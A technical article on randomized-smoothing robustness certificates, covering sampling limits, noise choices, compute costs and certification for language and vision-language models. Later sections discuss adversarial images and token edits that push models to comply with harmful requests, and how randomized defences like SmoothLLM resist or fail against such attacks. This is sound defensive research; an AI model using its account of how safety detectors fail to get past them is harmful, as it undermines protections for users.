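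With the second network, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1, about 60% more. Using that extra time to take 16,000 samples instead of 10,000 would raise the limit at σ = 0.5 only from 1.60 to 1.67, so for radii near 2.0 the time is better spent on the second network. Training takes far more computation on large datasets, because it first requires finding the best σ for each training image. This step took about 5,400 GPU-hours on ImageNet (128 GPUs for 42 hours), even with only 100 samples per noise level, compared with about 20 GPU-hours for the whole training process on CIFAR-10.

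### Other noise against l2 attacks

The noise level can also differ between the pixels of one image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves that varying the noise this way stretches the certified region. If pixel i has noise level σ_i and all votes agree, an attacker who changes only that pixel must change it by more than σ_i Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) to change the label. But the l2 radius is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the region, so the pixel with the least noise determines it. Adding noise to the other pixels protects against more perturbations but doesn't raise the limit on the radius.

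Changing the shape of the noise makes little difference either. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) tested several distributions whose density, like the Gaussian's, depends only on the distance from the input. None did better than Gaussian noise against l2 attacks. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (Shu, Xiao et al., 2024) replaced the square in the Gaussian's exponent with other powers. The certified radius hardly changed, and the paper's formula for it approaches the Gaussian one as the dimension grows.

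This is because, in high dimensions, almost all of this noise lands at nearly the same distance from the input, about σ√d. Two distributions with very different density curves can therefore produce almost the same noisy images, and at equal σ their sampling limits are then almost equal too.

### Uniform and Laplace noise

The choice of noise matters more when the attacker's budget is an l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. (Text needs different noise again, since nobody can shift a word by a small amount.)

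Suppose the noise on each coordinate is uniform between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube of side 2λ. A perturbation δ shifts the cube, and the part of the old cube that the new one no longer covers is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume. The top-class probability can fall by no more than this, a bound that Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, also prove. It stays above 1/2 within the l1 radius

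R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

The largest possible radius is λ, reached when p_A = 1. With n unanimous votes, the largest radius that can be certified is 2λ(α^(1/n) − 1/2), or about λ(1 − 13.8/n) at α = 0.001. At this α, 100 votes give 87% of the maximum, and 1,000 give 98.6%.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|z|/b) on each coordinate, where b sets its scale. Shifting the input by δ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ‖₁/b). The probability of the other labels starts at 1 − p_A and can grow by no more than that factor. It stays below 1/2 within

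R = b ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

This radius has no maximum in itself, but the number of samples limits how large a radius can be certified. Even if all n votes agree, 1 − p_A could still be about 6.9/n, so the limit is roughly b ln(n/13.8). Each tenfold increase in n raises this limit by 2.3b.

Yang and colleagues list the two formulas and prove a rule that covers both. If the noise on each coordinate is independent and symmetric, with a log-concave density, the largest provable l1 radius is the inverse CDF of the noise on one coordinate, evaluated at p_A. The sampling limit is therefore the value that the noise on one coordinate exceeds with probability 1 − α^(1/n), about 6.9/n. How fast this limit grows with n depends on how heavy the noise's tail is.

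The next table gives the l1 limits in units of σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate, so that the types of noise can be compared at equal strength. Uniform noise has λ = √3 σ, and Laplace noise has b = σ/√2.

| Samples n | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.50σ | 1.42σ |
| 1,000 | 1.71σ | 2.46σ | 3.03σ |
| 10,000 | 1.73σ | 3.20σ | 4.66σ |
| 100,000 | 1.73σ | 3.81σ | 6.28σ |
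| 1,000,000 | 1.73σ | 4.35σ | 7.91σ |
| Exact p_A = 1 | 1.73σ | infinite | infinite |

The sampling limit is severe when the radius formula grows without bound as p_A approaches 1. This happens with Gaussian and Laplace noise, where a practical number of samples can certify a radius of only a few σ, even if the classifier never changes its answer. With uniform noise, the formula has a maximum of 1.73σ, and 100,000 samples can certify all but about 0.01% of it. That maximum depends on the noise and not on the number of samples, so only a larger σ can raise it.

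Laplace noise also needs far fewer samples than Gaussian noise to certify large radii. Doubling the limit at 100,000 samples would take about 720 million samples with Laplace noise and more than 500 trillion with Gaussian noise. Noise with even heavier tails doesn't improve on this. For Pareto noise, whose tail falls only as a power of the distance, the radius given by Yang and colleagues' formula also grows logarithmically with the number of samples, and at equal σ each tenfold increase in samples adds less than it does for Laplace noise.

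### A higher limit is not always better

Yang and colleagues compared noise distributions for certifying robustness to l1 attacks, using 100,000 samples and the best σ at each radius. Uniform noise, which has the lowest limit in the table, gave the best results. On ImageNet it certified 49% of images at l1 radius 1.0 and 25% at radius 4.0, compared with 40% and 14% for Laplace noise.

One reason is that many images have a p_A well below 1. For the same σ and p_A, uniform noise gives a larger radius than either alternative when p_A is below about 0.93. Near p_A = 1/2, its radius increases with p_A about 2.4 times as fast as the radius for Laplace noise.

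The best σ also differs between the distributions. To certify an l1 radius of 4.0, uniform noise needs a σ of at least 2.3, while Laplace noise could certify it with a σ of 0.64. The uniform classifier therefore has to label images whose pixel values started between 0 and 1 and have moved by up to 4 in either direction. It manages this for a quarter of ImageNet, which suggests that a low limit need not matter much if the classifier can tolerate more noise.

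Levine and Feizi replace uniform noise with a scheme that has so few possible draws that the classifier can be run on every one. This removes the sampling limit for l1 attacks on ordinary digital images.

### Comparing l1 and l2 radii

These l1 radii can't be compared directly with the l2 radii in earlier sections. A perturbation that changes 1,000 coordinates by 8 brightness steps each has an l2 norm of about 1 but an l1 norm of about 31. The l1 norm is never smaller than the l2 norm, so an l2 certificate of radius 1 also covers every perturbation of l1 norm below 1. The Gaussian column in the table therefore needs no separate formula.

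Converting an l1 guarantee to an l2 guarantee divides the radius by √d, which is 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. An l1 radius of 4.0 therefore guarantees an l2 radius of only about 0.01. So the 6.28σ for Laplace noise is no improvement on the 3.81σ for Gaussian noise for protection against l2 attacks.

The same factor, √d, applies when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount (an l∞ budget). At σ = 1, the Gaussian limit for 100,000 samples becomes 3.81/388, or about 2.5 brightness steps. Yang and colleagues prove that no other noise avoids this dependence on √d if the certificate uses only the label probabilities and the smoothed classifier remains useful.

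## What do 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per input cost?

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY on an ImageNet photograph by passing 100,000 noisy copies of it through ResNet-50, a mid-sized network. This took 110 seconds on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, or about 1.1 milliseconds per forward pass. A CIFAR-10 image, which has only 32 × 32 pixels, took 15 seconds.

At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours for each noise level. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take about 1,530 hours, or 64 days. *RRISE* also gives over 1,500 GPU-hours, calculated from the same 110 seconds. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of the ImageNet images, so a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

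### What would larger radii take?

The next table multiplies the 1.1 milliseconds by the number of samples each radius requires at α = 0.001. The times are for one ImageNet image and assume that all votes agree.

| Radius | Time on one RTX 2080 Ti | Time on a GPU 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 6 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 4σ | 4 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| 5σ | 7.4 hours | 4.4 minutes |
| 6σ | 89 days | 21 hours |
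| 7σ | 188 years | 1.9 years |

A faster chip shortens all of these times by the same factor, but the number of samples required grows roughly like exp(R²/(2σ²)). A GPU 100 times as fast could process ten million copies instead of 100,000 in 110 seconds, which would raise the sampling limit from 3.81σ to 4.83σ.

### Have newer GPUs made certification cheap?

This many passes take less time than one might expect. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* reports 80 seconds per ImageNet image for standard smoothing on an A800, a data-centre GPU, and 4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100, which is longer than Cohen and colleagues needed in 2019. Lin and colleagues certified a vision transformer, a larger network than ResNet-50, and the extra computation per pass offset the gain from the better GPU. The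 A100 dates from 2020, so current GPUs would be faster, but current models are larger too.

Software also affects running time. Lin and colleagues report 9.8 seconds for CIFAR-10, more than twice the A800 figure, although the two chips have nearly the same computing power. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that papers on certification rarely compare computing requirements in enough detail for users to judge which methods they have the resources to run. They recommend reporting the hardware a method needs, its running time and how well it runs in parallel.

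Certification is much slower on small devices, which have too little memory and computing power to process many noisy copies of an image at once. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact computer for robots and similar machines, Lin and colleagues needed 91.8 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with the type of network that took 9.8 seconds on the A100. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certifying an image took 691 seconds, even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small.

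### Total work and waiting time

The 100,000 passes are independent, so many GPUs can share them. Hong and colleagues certified ImageNet images in 27.1 seconds each on four V100 GPUs, processing the noisy copies in batches of 2,000. That is about a quarter of the 110 seconds Cohen and colleagues needed, but the total GPU time was almost the same, at 108 GPU-seconds.

The small first draw, used to guess the top label, can run at the same time as the second. The software can count the second draw's votes for every label and look up the guessed label afterwards. With enough GPUs, the total wait could in principle be little more than the time for one pass.

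Parallel computing shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Certifying every picture from a camera that takes ten a second would require 1,100 of the GPUs Cohen and colleagues used, running continuously. Certifying a radius of 6σ for one image within a minute would take about 128,000 of them.

Smoothing needs only modest memory, as Cullen and colleagues point out, because each GPU only has to hold the model. Methods that trace ranges of possible values through the network usually need just one pass, but that pass takes so much time and memory that it limits the size of the models they can certify. Smoothing can certify a model of any size, as long as the user has enough computing power to run it the required number of times.

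### Prediction is much cheaper than certification

PREDICT took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies, about 1/700 of the time CERTIFY took. It needs fewer copies because it only has to establish which label is most common, while certifying a large radius requires establishing that other labels are extremely rare.

A service that handles a million images a day would need two of these cards to label them with PREDICT, and about 1,270 to certify them all with 100,000 samples per image.

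PREDICT gives no radius, but its user can still have a guarantee about accuracy. Suppose the developer certifies a random sample of typical images in advance and finds that 49% are correctly labelled and certified at radius 0.5. If the images in use come from the same source, the smoothed classifier will label about 49% of them correctly even when an attacker changes every image by less than 0.5, though PREDICT may still abstain on some of these. The user would have to certify each image separately to find out which ones belong to the 49%.

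### What does a denoiser add?

Many recent certificates use a base classifier that needs far more compute than ResNet-50. In denoised smoothing, a network called a denoiser removes the noise from each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The two networks together act as f, so the radius theorem and the sampling limit stay the same. The first version, from 2020, needed specially trained denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with a publicly available diffusion model.

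A diffusion model learns to remove noise of many strengths, so one model can serve every noise level, whereas earlier methods trained a new network for each. Carlini and colleagues choose the setting that matches σ, run the model once on each noisy copy and give the result to the classifier. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues, though the newer classifier was also trained on more data.

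| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 50 million parameters | 552 million parameters |
| Classifier | 87 million parameters | 305 million parameters |
| Noisy copies per image | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Images certified | 10,000 | 1,000 |

For CIFAR-10, an A100 processed 825 noisy copies per second, so one certificate using 100,000 copies took about two minutes. Certifying the full test set took about 14 GPU-days for each noise level.

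The ImageNet time is harder to work out. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32, which cannot be the time for a whole certificate, because the much smaller CIFAR-10 models would need 12 seconds for 10,000 noisy copies. A certificate would take more than four hours if 1.5 seconds is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for each batch of 32. The second reading is more plausible, since the same method took 3 minutes 52 seconds with a smaller classifier in the A800 tests.

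Those tests compared several methods on 500 ImageNet images. The last three columns of the table show certified accuracy with the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Samples | Time per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues' method | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
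| DiffSmooth | 10,000 | 5 min 35 s | 62.2% | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| DensePure | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% |
| rRCM | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |
| rRCM | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0% | 45.6% | 28.0% |

Carlini and colleagues' method takes 23 milliseconds per noisy copy, about 29 times as long as standard smoothing. With 100,000 samples, it would need almost 40 minutes per image.

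DensePure removes the noise in several steps and takes an extra majority vote for each noisy copy, so it takes more than 13 times as long as Carlini and colleagues' method. DensePure certifies 3.6 percentage points more images at radius 0.5 but fewer at the two larger radii. DiffSmooth also adds an extra vote but needs much less computation.

Carlini and colleagues had already found that classifiers recognised images denoised in a single step more reliably than images denoised by the usual step-by-step process, even though the one-step images were blurrier. The usual process introduces a little fresh noise at each step, and the model tends to add details that were not in the original picture. A method without the fresh noise did better than the single step. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, it raised the larger classifier's accuracy from 50.8% to 54.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per noisy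 sample, or 3.5 million times for a certificate that uses 100,000 samples.

The last two rows show rRCM, the new method from the A800 paper. It learns to recognise noisy images directly, so one network replaces both the denoiser and the classifier. This shifts computation from inference to training, which includes a long first stage and a separate round of fine-tuning for each noise level.

Better base classifiers also make the sampling limit matter more. At σ = 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 38% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5, close to the limit of 1.60 for their 10,000 samples. The classifier was almost never wrong under noise for more than a third of the images, so more samples might have certified a larger radius for them. But the denoiser that made the votes so consistent also greatly increased the compute needed for each vote.

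### Who needs certificates at run time?

At run time, a system can use a certificate to decide whether to trust its answer to a particular input. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which the system receives an input that an attacker may have changed by up to a distance r. If the certified radius around the received input is larger than r, the original input lies within that radius and gets the same label, so the attack has not changed the answer. Otherwise the system abstains.

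Cullen and colleagues warn that such a certificate does not show that the label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. An attacker who can make changes larger than r may be able to move the input well inside the region of a wrong label, where it also gets a certificate. They argue that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate, though they accept that the label stays the same if the attacker's limit is known and the certificate covers it. Computing certificates at run time therefore makes sense mainly when there is good reason to believe in such a limit.

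*RRISE* lists self-driving cars, robots and speech recognition as applications for which standard certification is too slow. Lin and colleagues say that such systems often have to certify decisions on the device itself. A system that must answer within a tenth of a second has time for about 90 passes at Cohen and colleagues' speed, which limits the radius to 1.45σ. With a full second, the radius could reach about 2.4σ. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider even 2,000 passes too much computation for many deployed systems.

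Some decisions can wait longer. A hospital could often spend two minutes on a medical scan, which is enough for 100,000 passes through a model like ResNet-50. With DensePure, the hospital would wait almost an hour for a certificate based on 10,000.

Researchers comparing models and developers testing one before release need to certify only a sample of images, which they can do overnight. Delattre and colleagues, for example, used a single A100 to certify 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. At the A800 speed for standard smoothing, the ImageNet part would take little more than an hour.

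For offline tests, certifying more images is often a better use of computing time than drawing more noisy copies of each. Certifying 500 images with 100,000 copies each takes 50 million passes, or 15 hours on Cohen and colleagues' card. The same number of passes could certify 5,000 images with 10,000 copies each, which would cut the standard error of an accuracy near 50% from 2.2 percentage points to 0.7 but lower the sampling limit to 3.20σ. In the rRCM tests, going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies took almost nine times as long and raised certified accuracy by at most one percentage point at any radius up to 2.5. Using 100,000 copies is worthwhile when the radii of interest are close to or above 3.20σ.

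## What can be certified for language and vision-language models?

A chatbot with billions of parameters has the same sampling limit as a small image network, but each vote takes far more computation. A language model also writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and an attacker can change its input by replacing words, which Gaussian noise on pixels does not cover.

### How long does one certificate take?

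A language model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore performs about 7 × 10¹² operations to read a 500-token prompt. On an accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, reading the prompt takes 17.5 milliseconds, and processing 100,000 noisy copies of it takes 29 minutes. A model ten times as large would take almost five hours.

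These times are enough only if the first token of the output is the label. Writing a 200-token answer adds 40% to the operations, and a model that first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning needs five times as many in total. The time grows by more than the number of operations, because the model writes one token at a time and has to load all its parameters from memory at each step. Processing many noisy copies together spreads the loading time across them.

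Measured times are longer than the estimate. In their paper on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, Seferis and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds for 100 noisy copies and about 38 seconds for 1,000, using four A100 GPUs. The second figure works out to 0.15 GPU-seconds per copy, nearly nine times the estimate above. An A100 cannot reach 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and their system also processes an image, writes an answer and has a second model judge it. At that speed, 100,000 copies would take the four GPUs more than an hour.

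Using fewer noise samples takes much less time. Processing up to about 50 noisy copies took 1.6 seconds, hardly longer than a single answer, because the GPUs had room to process them together. Seferis and colleagues note that a commercial service may not have this spare room, since it already fills its batches with other users' requests. A proxy certificate, which Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose for language models, needs only one pass for the certification step, but its guarantee holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

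### Turning answers into votes

A vision-language model rarely produces exactly the same paragraph for two noisy copies of an image. If every distinct text counted as its own label, no label would reach a majority of the votes. Seferis and colleagues therefore add a judge, usually another language model, that sorts the answers into classes. The vision-language model and the judge together act as the base classifier f. They add noise to the image but not to the text of the question.

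For content moderation, the judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, so the smoothed system returns one of these labels instead of an answer. For a robot, the classes are its possible commands, such as driving forward or opening the gripper, and the judge only has to correct typing errors.

Free-form answers have to be grouped by meaning before votes can be counted. The first answer starts a cluster, and the judge compares each later answer with the ones already stored. If the judge finds a stored answer with the same meaning, that stored answer gets another vote. Otherwise, the new answer starts its own cluster. The procedure returns the stored answer with the most votes.

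This works well if "has the same meaning" divides answers into separate groups. In practice, an answer may resemble two others that do not resemble each other, so the cluster it counts toward can depend on the order of the samples. A safer version would follow CERTIFY, choosing a reference answer from the first draw and then counting how many fresh answers the judge labels as equivalent to it.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same noisy image can produce different answers. The certificate still holds as long as the model makes these random choices independently for each noisy copy. The top-class probability p_A is then taken over both the noise and the choice of words, and the radius theorem still applies because it also holds when f returns a probability for each label.

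### What if the judge makes mistakes?

Let p be the true share of harmless answers and q the share that the judge labels harmless. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge is wrong with the same probability e, below one half, on both kinds of answer. Then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and so p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

They compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on q from the votes and convert it into a bound on p with the second formula. If the bound on q is 0.95 and e is 0.02, the bound on p is 0.969. The correction raises any bound that is already above one half, because equal errors pull the observed share towards one half. They conclude that a user who knows only that e is below one half can safely leave the bound uncorrected.

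The corrected bound is risky unless the user knows the judge's error rate e exactly; an upper limit on e is not enough. With 1,000 unanimous votes and e = 0.005, the bound on p is 0.9981 and the radius is 2.89σ, above the sampling limit of 2.46σ. With e = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. Suppose the user enters 0.005 but the judge makes no errors and the true p is 0.9975. All 1,000 votes then agree in 8% of runs, and each time the certified radius is too large, although α allows this in only 0.1% of runs.

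The uncorrected bound has a different weakness, which is that it relies on errors in the two directions being equally likely. Suppose instead that the judge never mislabels a harmless answer but passes a share a of the harmful ones as harmless. Then

1 − q = (1 − p)(1 − a), and so p = (q − a)/(1 − a).

This p is below q unless both are 1, so the uncorrected bound is too high. An extreme example is a judge that calls every answer harmless. If 60% of the answers are harmless, the judge is wrong 40% of the time, which is still less than half. All its votes agree, so 1,000 votes give a certified radius of 2.46σ, but the radius for the true p of 0.6 is only 0.25σ.

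Moderate errors in this direction reduce the limit on the certified radius only slightly if the user corrects for them. After n unanimous votes, the corrected bound is about 1 − 6.9/(n(1 − a)) at α = 0.001, the same as for a perfect judge with n(1 − a) samples. With 1,000 samples, a judge that misses 10% of harmful answers lowers the limit from 2.46σ to 2.43σ, and one that misses half lowers it to 2.20σ. Here an upper limit on a is enough, because a larger a always lowers the bound on p. If the judge catches all of 300 harmful test answers, a is at most 1% with 95% confidence by the rule of three, provided that the test answers resemble those the noisy images produce.

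A developer can also skip the correction and certify the judge's verdict directly. The certificate then guarantees that the judge will still label most answers harmless, even if those labels are wrong.

### What did the vision-language experiments certify?

Seferis and colleagues paired 40 harmful requests with an image. An aligned model should refuse such requests, but an attacker can alter the image so that the model complies. They tested LLaVA 1.6, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the judge. The main tests used σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and up to 10,000 samples.

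On average, the radius certified with 100 samples was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and about 50% of the radius with 10,000. Their scaling formula for image classifiers predicts 56% and 49%, which they consider good agreement. But if every vote were unanimous, the radii would equal the sampling limits for the three sample counts, 1.50σ, 2.46σ and 3.20σ, which give almost the same ratios, 61% and 47%. We therefore cannot tell from the averages whether the formula works or most prompts are close to the limit.

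The second explanation is plausible because the estimated values of p_A cluster near 1. They are even closer to 1 for Llama 3.2, an 11-billion-parameter model that refuses harmful requests more reliably. The scaling results were similar for this model, for σ = 0.25 and σ = 1, and for a second set of images chosen to match the requests.

Averaged over radii, certified accuracy was about 10% lower with 80 to 100 samples than with 1,000, though it is necessarily zero beyond the largest radius the smaller sample can certify. A small sample is most useful for finding inputs that could not be certified even with more samples. For example, the model mostly complied with one request under noise, and a handful of samples is enough to see that a longer run would certify nothing.

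Even the largest of these radii is far too small to cover an attacker who can change every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 8 brightness steps. Cullen and colleagues add that such certificates are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images.

A majority of harmless answers is also a weak standard for safety. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the theorem guarantees that at distance σ at least 93% of answers are still harmless, so a user who receives one random answer could get a harmful one 7% of the time. Suppose a developer requires at least 99% harmless answers at every point within the radius. The largest certifiable radius is then

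σ(Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) − Φ⁻¹(0.99)).

If an answer must keep a probability of at least 99% under noise, the largest radius that can be certified at 99.9% confidence is 0.14σ with 1,000 samples and about 1.5σ with 100,000. No radius can be certified with 100 samples, because even a unanimous vote shows only that the answer's probability is at least 93.3%.

### How does the limit look for text?

Certificates for text use noise that randomly hides, deletes or replaces words. The radius is then the number of words or tokens an attacker may change.

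Masking is the simplest case. Each token independently becomes a blank with probability β. If an attacker replaces d tokens, a noisy copy hides all of them with probability β^d, and then nothing is left to distinguish the attacked prompt from the original. In the other copies, the worst possible f could always fail. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive the resulting bound for the attacked prompt,

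p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d),

and show that p_A alone cannot give a better one. A majority vote keeps its label as long as the right-hand side is above one half. The table gives the largest number of replaced tokens for which this holds, with all votes unanimous and α = 0.001.

| Tokens masked (β) | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Exact p_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
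| 95% | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 56 | 67 | 68 |

The maximum radius is finite even when p_A is 1, as with uniform noise against l1 attacks, and 1,000 samples are enough to reach it or come within one token of it, so more samples hardly help. A larger radius requires masking more tokens, and the model must then predict the right label from the few that remain.

Replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary gives almost the same certificate as masking at any practical number of votes, and Chen and colleagues prove that the two certificates become identical as the vocabulary grows. In theory, random replacement has an unlimited radius when p_A is exactly 1, because the noise can turn any text into any other. But suppose the noise replaces 10% of tokens and the vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The attacker's chosen token then appears at a given position in 90% of noisy copies of the attacked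 prompt, but in only two in a million copies of the original. An f that fails whenever this token is present would hardly ever fail in the votes on the original prompt. To certify one replaced token by majority vote at α = 0.001, the user would need more than 6 million unanimous votes, and for two tokens almost 3 trillion.

Randomly deleting words also gives certificates against edits that change the text's length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. If the noise deletes each word with a fixed probability ρ and the attacker makes k edits of one kind, the bounds are as follows, apart from a negligible term.

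| Attacker's k edits | Lower bound for the edited text | Most edits at ρ = 0.9, n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements | p_A − (1 − ρ^k) | 6 |
| Insertions | ρ^k p_A | 6 |
| Deletions | 1 − (1 − p_A)/ρ^k | 53 |

The last column assumes unanimous votes and α = 0.001. Only the limit for deletions keeps growing with n, at the same logarithmic rate as for Laplace noise. A certificate against every kind of edit is limited to the lowest of the three numbers, which stays at six here.

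Longer texts can tolerate more deletion, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length to keep roughly the same number of words. If about 20 words are enough, a 200-word text allows a deletion rate of 90% and six replacements, while a 2,000-word text allows 99% and 68 replacements. They tested this on reviews, spam and unreliable news with RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than current chatbots, using 1,000 samples to predict and 4,000 to certify. The average radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. They also report that the certificate covers up to 10³⁰ times as many texts. This corresponds to only around five more edits, because a text of a few hundred words has millions of possible one-word edits.

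### What have certificates for large language models achieved?

Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors, which are language models instructed to decide whether a request is harmful. They add noise to 10% of the tokens, have another model repair the text, and pass the result to the detector. They use a million noisy copies of each of 50 harmful requests. For the 7-billion-parameter example above, processing that many copies of a 500-token request would take almost five hours.

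With noise on only 10% of tokens, a majority vote could not certify robustness to even one replaced token. Chen and colleagues get a positive radius by using a threshold far below a majority. Their smoothed detector flags a request if at least 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ of its noisy copies (about one in 22,000) look harmful. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in a test of six configurations, the average radius fell to zero.

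The low threshold means the detector may need to run many copies of a request. If a changed request is inside the certified radius but its flag rate is only just above the threshold, the system must run about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing even one flag. With 1,000 copies, the chance is less than 5%. The threshold is also useful only if harmless requests almost never produce a flag. The threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ may have been chosen because it is the 99% upper bound on a rate after no events in 100,000 trials.

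The masking bound gives the largest radius this set-up can certify. At α = 0.01, it is four tokens with a million samples and three with 10,000. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request three times to make it longer, the average radius for Llama-3-8B with masking was 3.94, so nearly every request was at the limit. Masking 25% of tokens raises the limit to seven, and the average for requests repeated five times was 6.84. More samples would not raise either limit, because the threshold rules out certifying one more token. For the original requests, Chen and colleagues calculate that reducing n from a million to 10,000 would lower the average from 1.64 to 1.39.

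*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses far fewer noise samples. Its method first shortens the text to its most important words, then replaces some of these with synonyms and discards noisy copies whose meaning has drifted. The table compares the two sets of results. The first two rows use random replacement tokens.

| Model and task | n | α | Average certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
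| GPT-4o, harmful requests | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 2.02 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful requests | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.54 tokens |
| ChatGPT-3.5, film reviews | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.58 words |
| ChatGPT-3.5, news topics | 1,000 | 0.05 | 3.51 words |
| ChatGPT-3.5, school maths problems | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.16 words |

The last three rows are better read as estimates than as guarantees. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker who edits the original may also affect which words remain after shortening. The proof treats two noisy copies as identical if all the changed words are replaced, which is true for blanks but not necessarily for synonyms, because a synonym depends on the word it replaces. The formula also multiplies the possible damage by a "stability" factor between 0 and 1, and only the value 1 is safe without a proof for the specific model. The method also discards copies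 before it counts the votes, so the usual masking bound does not apply to the remaining votes. At α = 0.05, even a valid method could issue up to 100 false certificates on average over the 2,000 examples in each dataset.

### Voting over a handful of copies

Some defences make a few randomly altered copies of a prompt and follow the majority, without computing a certificate. They may stop many attacks, but almost nothing can be certified from so few votes. With ten unanimous votes at α = 0.001, masking cannot certify robustness to even one replaced token unless it hides about 99.9% of the text.

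Surviving an attack does not certify a defence, because there may be successful attacks that the attacker did not find. Chen and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who had full knowledge of the system and could add 20 tokens to a request. Defences without randomness blocked at most 2% of the attacks, while three randomised ones, including SmoothLLM, which alters characters at random, blocked 62% to 88%. But 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, so successful attacks very probably existed in most of these cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the randomness mainly made them harder to find. Their certificate for SmoothLLM's type of noise covered an average of 3.84 changed characters with GPT-4o and required a million copies of each request.

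### What do these certificates leave uncovered?

An attacker who can write a long prompt can make more than two or three changes. Chen and colleagues' certificate does not cover insertions. In a separate test, they keep the first ten tokens of the request fixed, add padding at the end, and apply noise to everything after the tenth token. With masking, Llama-3-8B tolerates an average of 6.57 replaced tokens in the noisy part, but this does not certify added text of arbitrary length. Masking that whole part gives an infinite radius because the detector then receives nothing the attacker can change, but it also cannot detect anything harmful in that part.

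Rewording is harder still, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a request without changing its meaning, and adding "not" can reverse it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens of each harmful request someone could change before it might stop being harmful. The average was 2.12, so the certified average of 2.02 for GPT-4o is close to the most that a certificate counting replaced tokens should guarantee for such short requests. For requests repeated five times, the estimate rises to 14.60, but the best certified average is 6.84.

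For vision-language models, a certificate for the image assumes that the question stays the same, so it does not cover an attacker who also rewords the question. Seferis and colleagues leave noise for text inputs to future work.

Open-ended answers can be certified only through the classes a judge assigns to them. This works for a maths problem, where the final number can serve as the class. For an essay or medical advice, an answer certified to stay "harmless" can still change in every other respect, including whether it is correct. Chen and colleagues describe a judge that checks an answer's correctness or reasoning, but they expect useful certificates of this kind to require more information about the model than p_A alone.

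## Can a method with fewer samples escape the limit, and what does it give up?

Several newer methods certify an input with far fewer than 100,000 runs of the model. Most of them avoid samples that aren't needed to certify a modest radius, but they do not raise the sampling limit. To certify a radius larger than σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), a method has to weaken the guarantee or use information about f beyond its votes.

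### Stopping early

Many users only want to know whether an input is safe up to one fixed radius. At σ = 1, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A to be above 0.69. If 95% of the first few hundred votes agree, or only 40% do, the answer is already clear and the remaining 99,000 or so samples are unnecessary.

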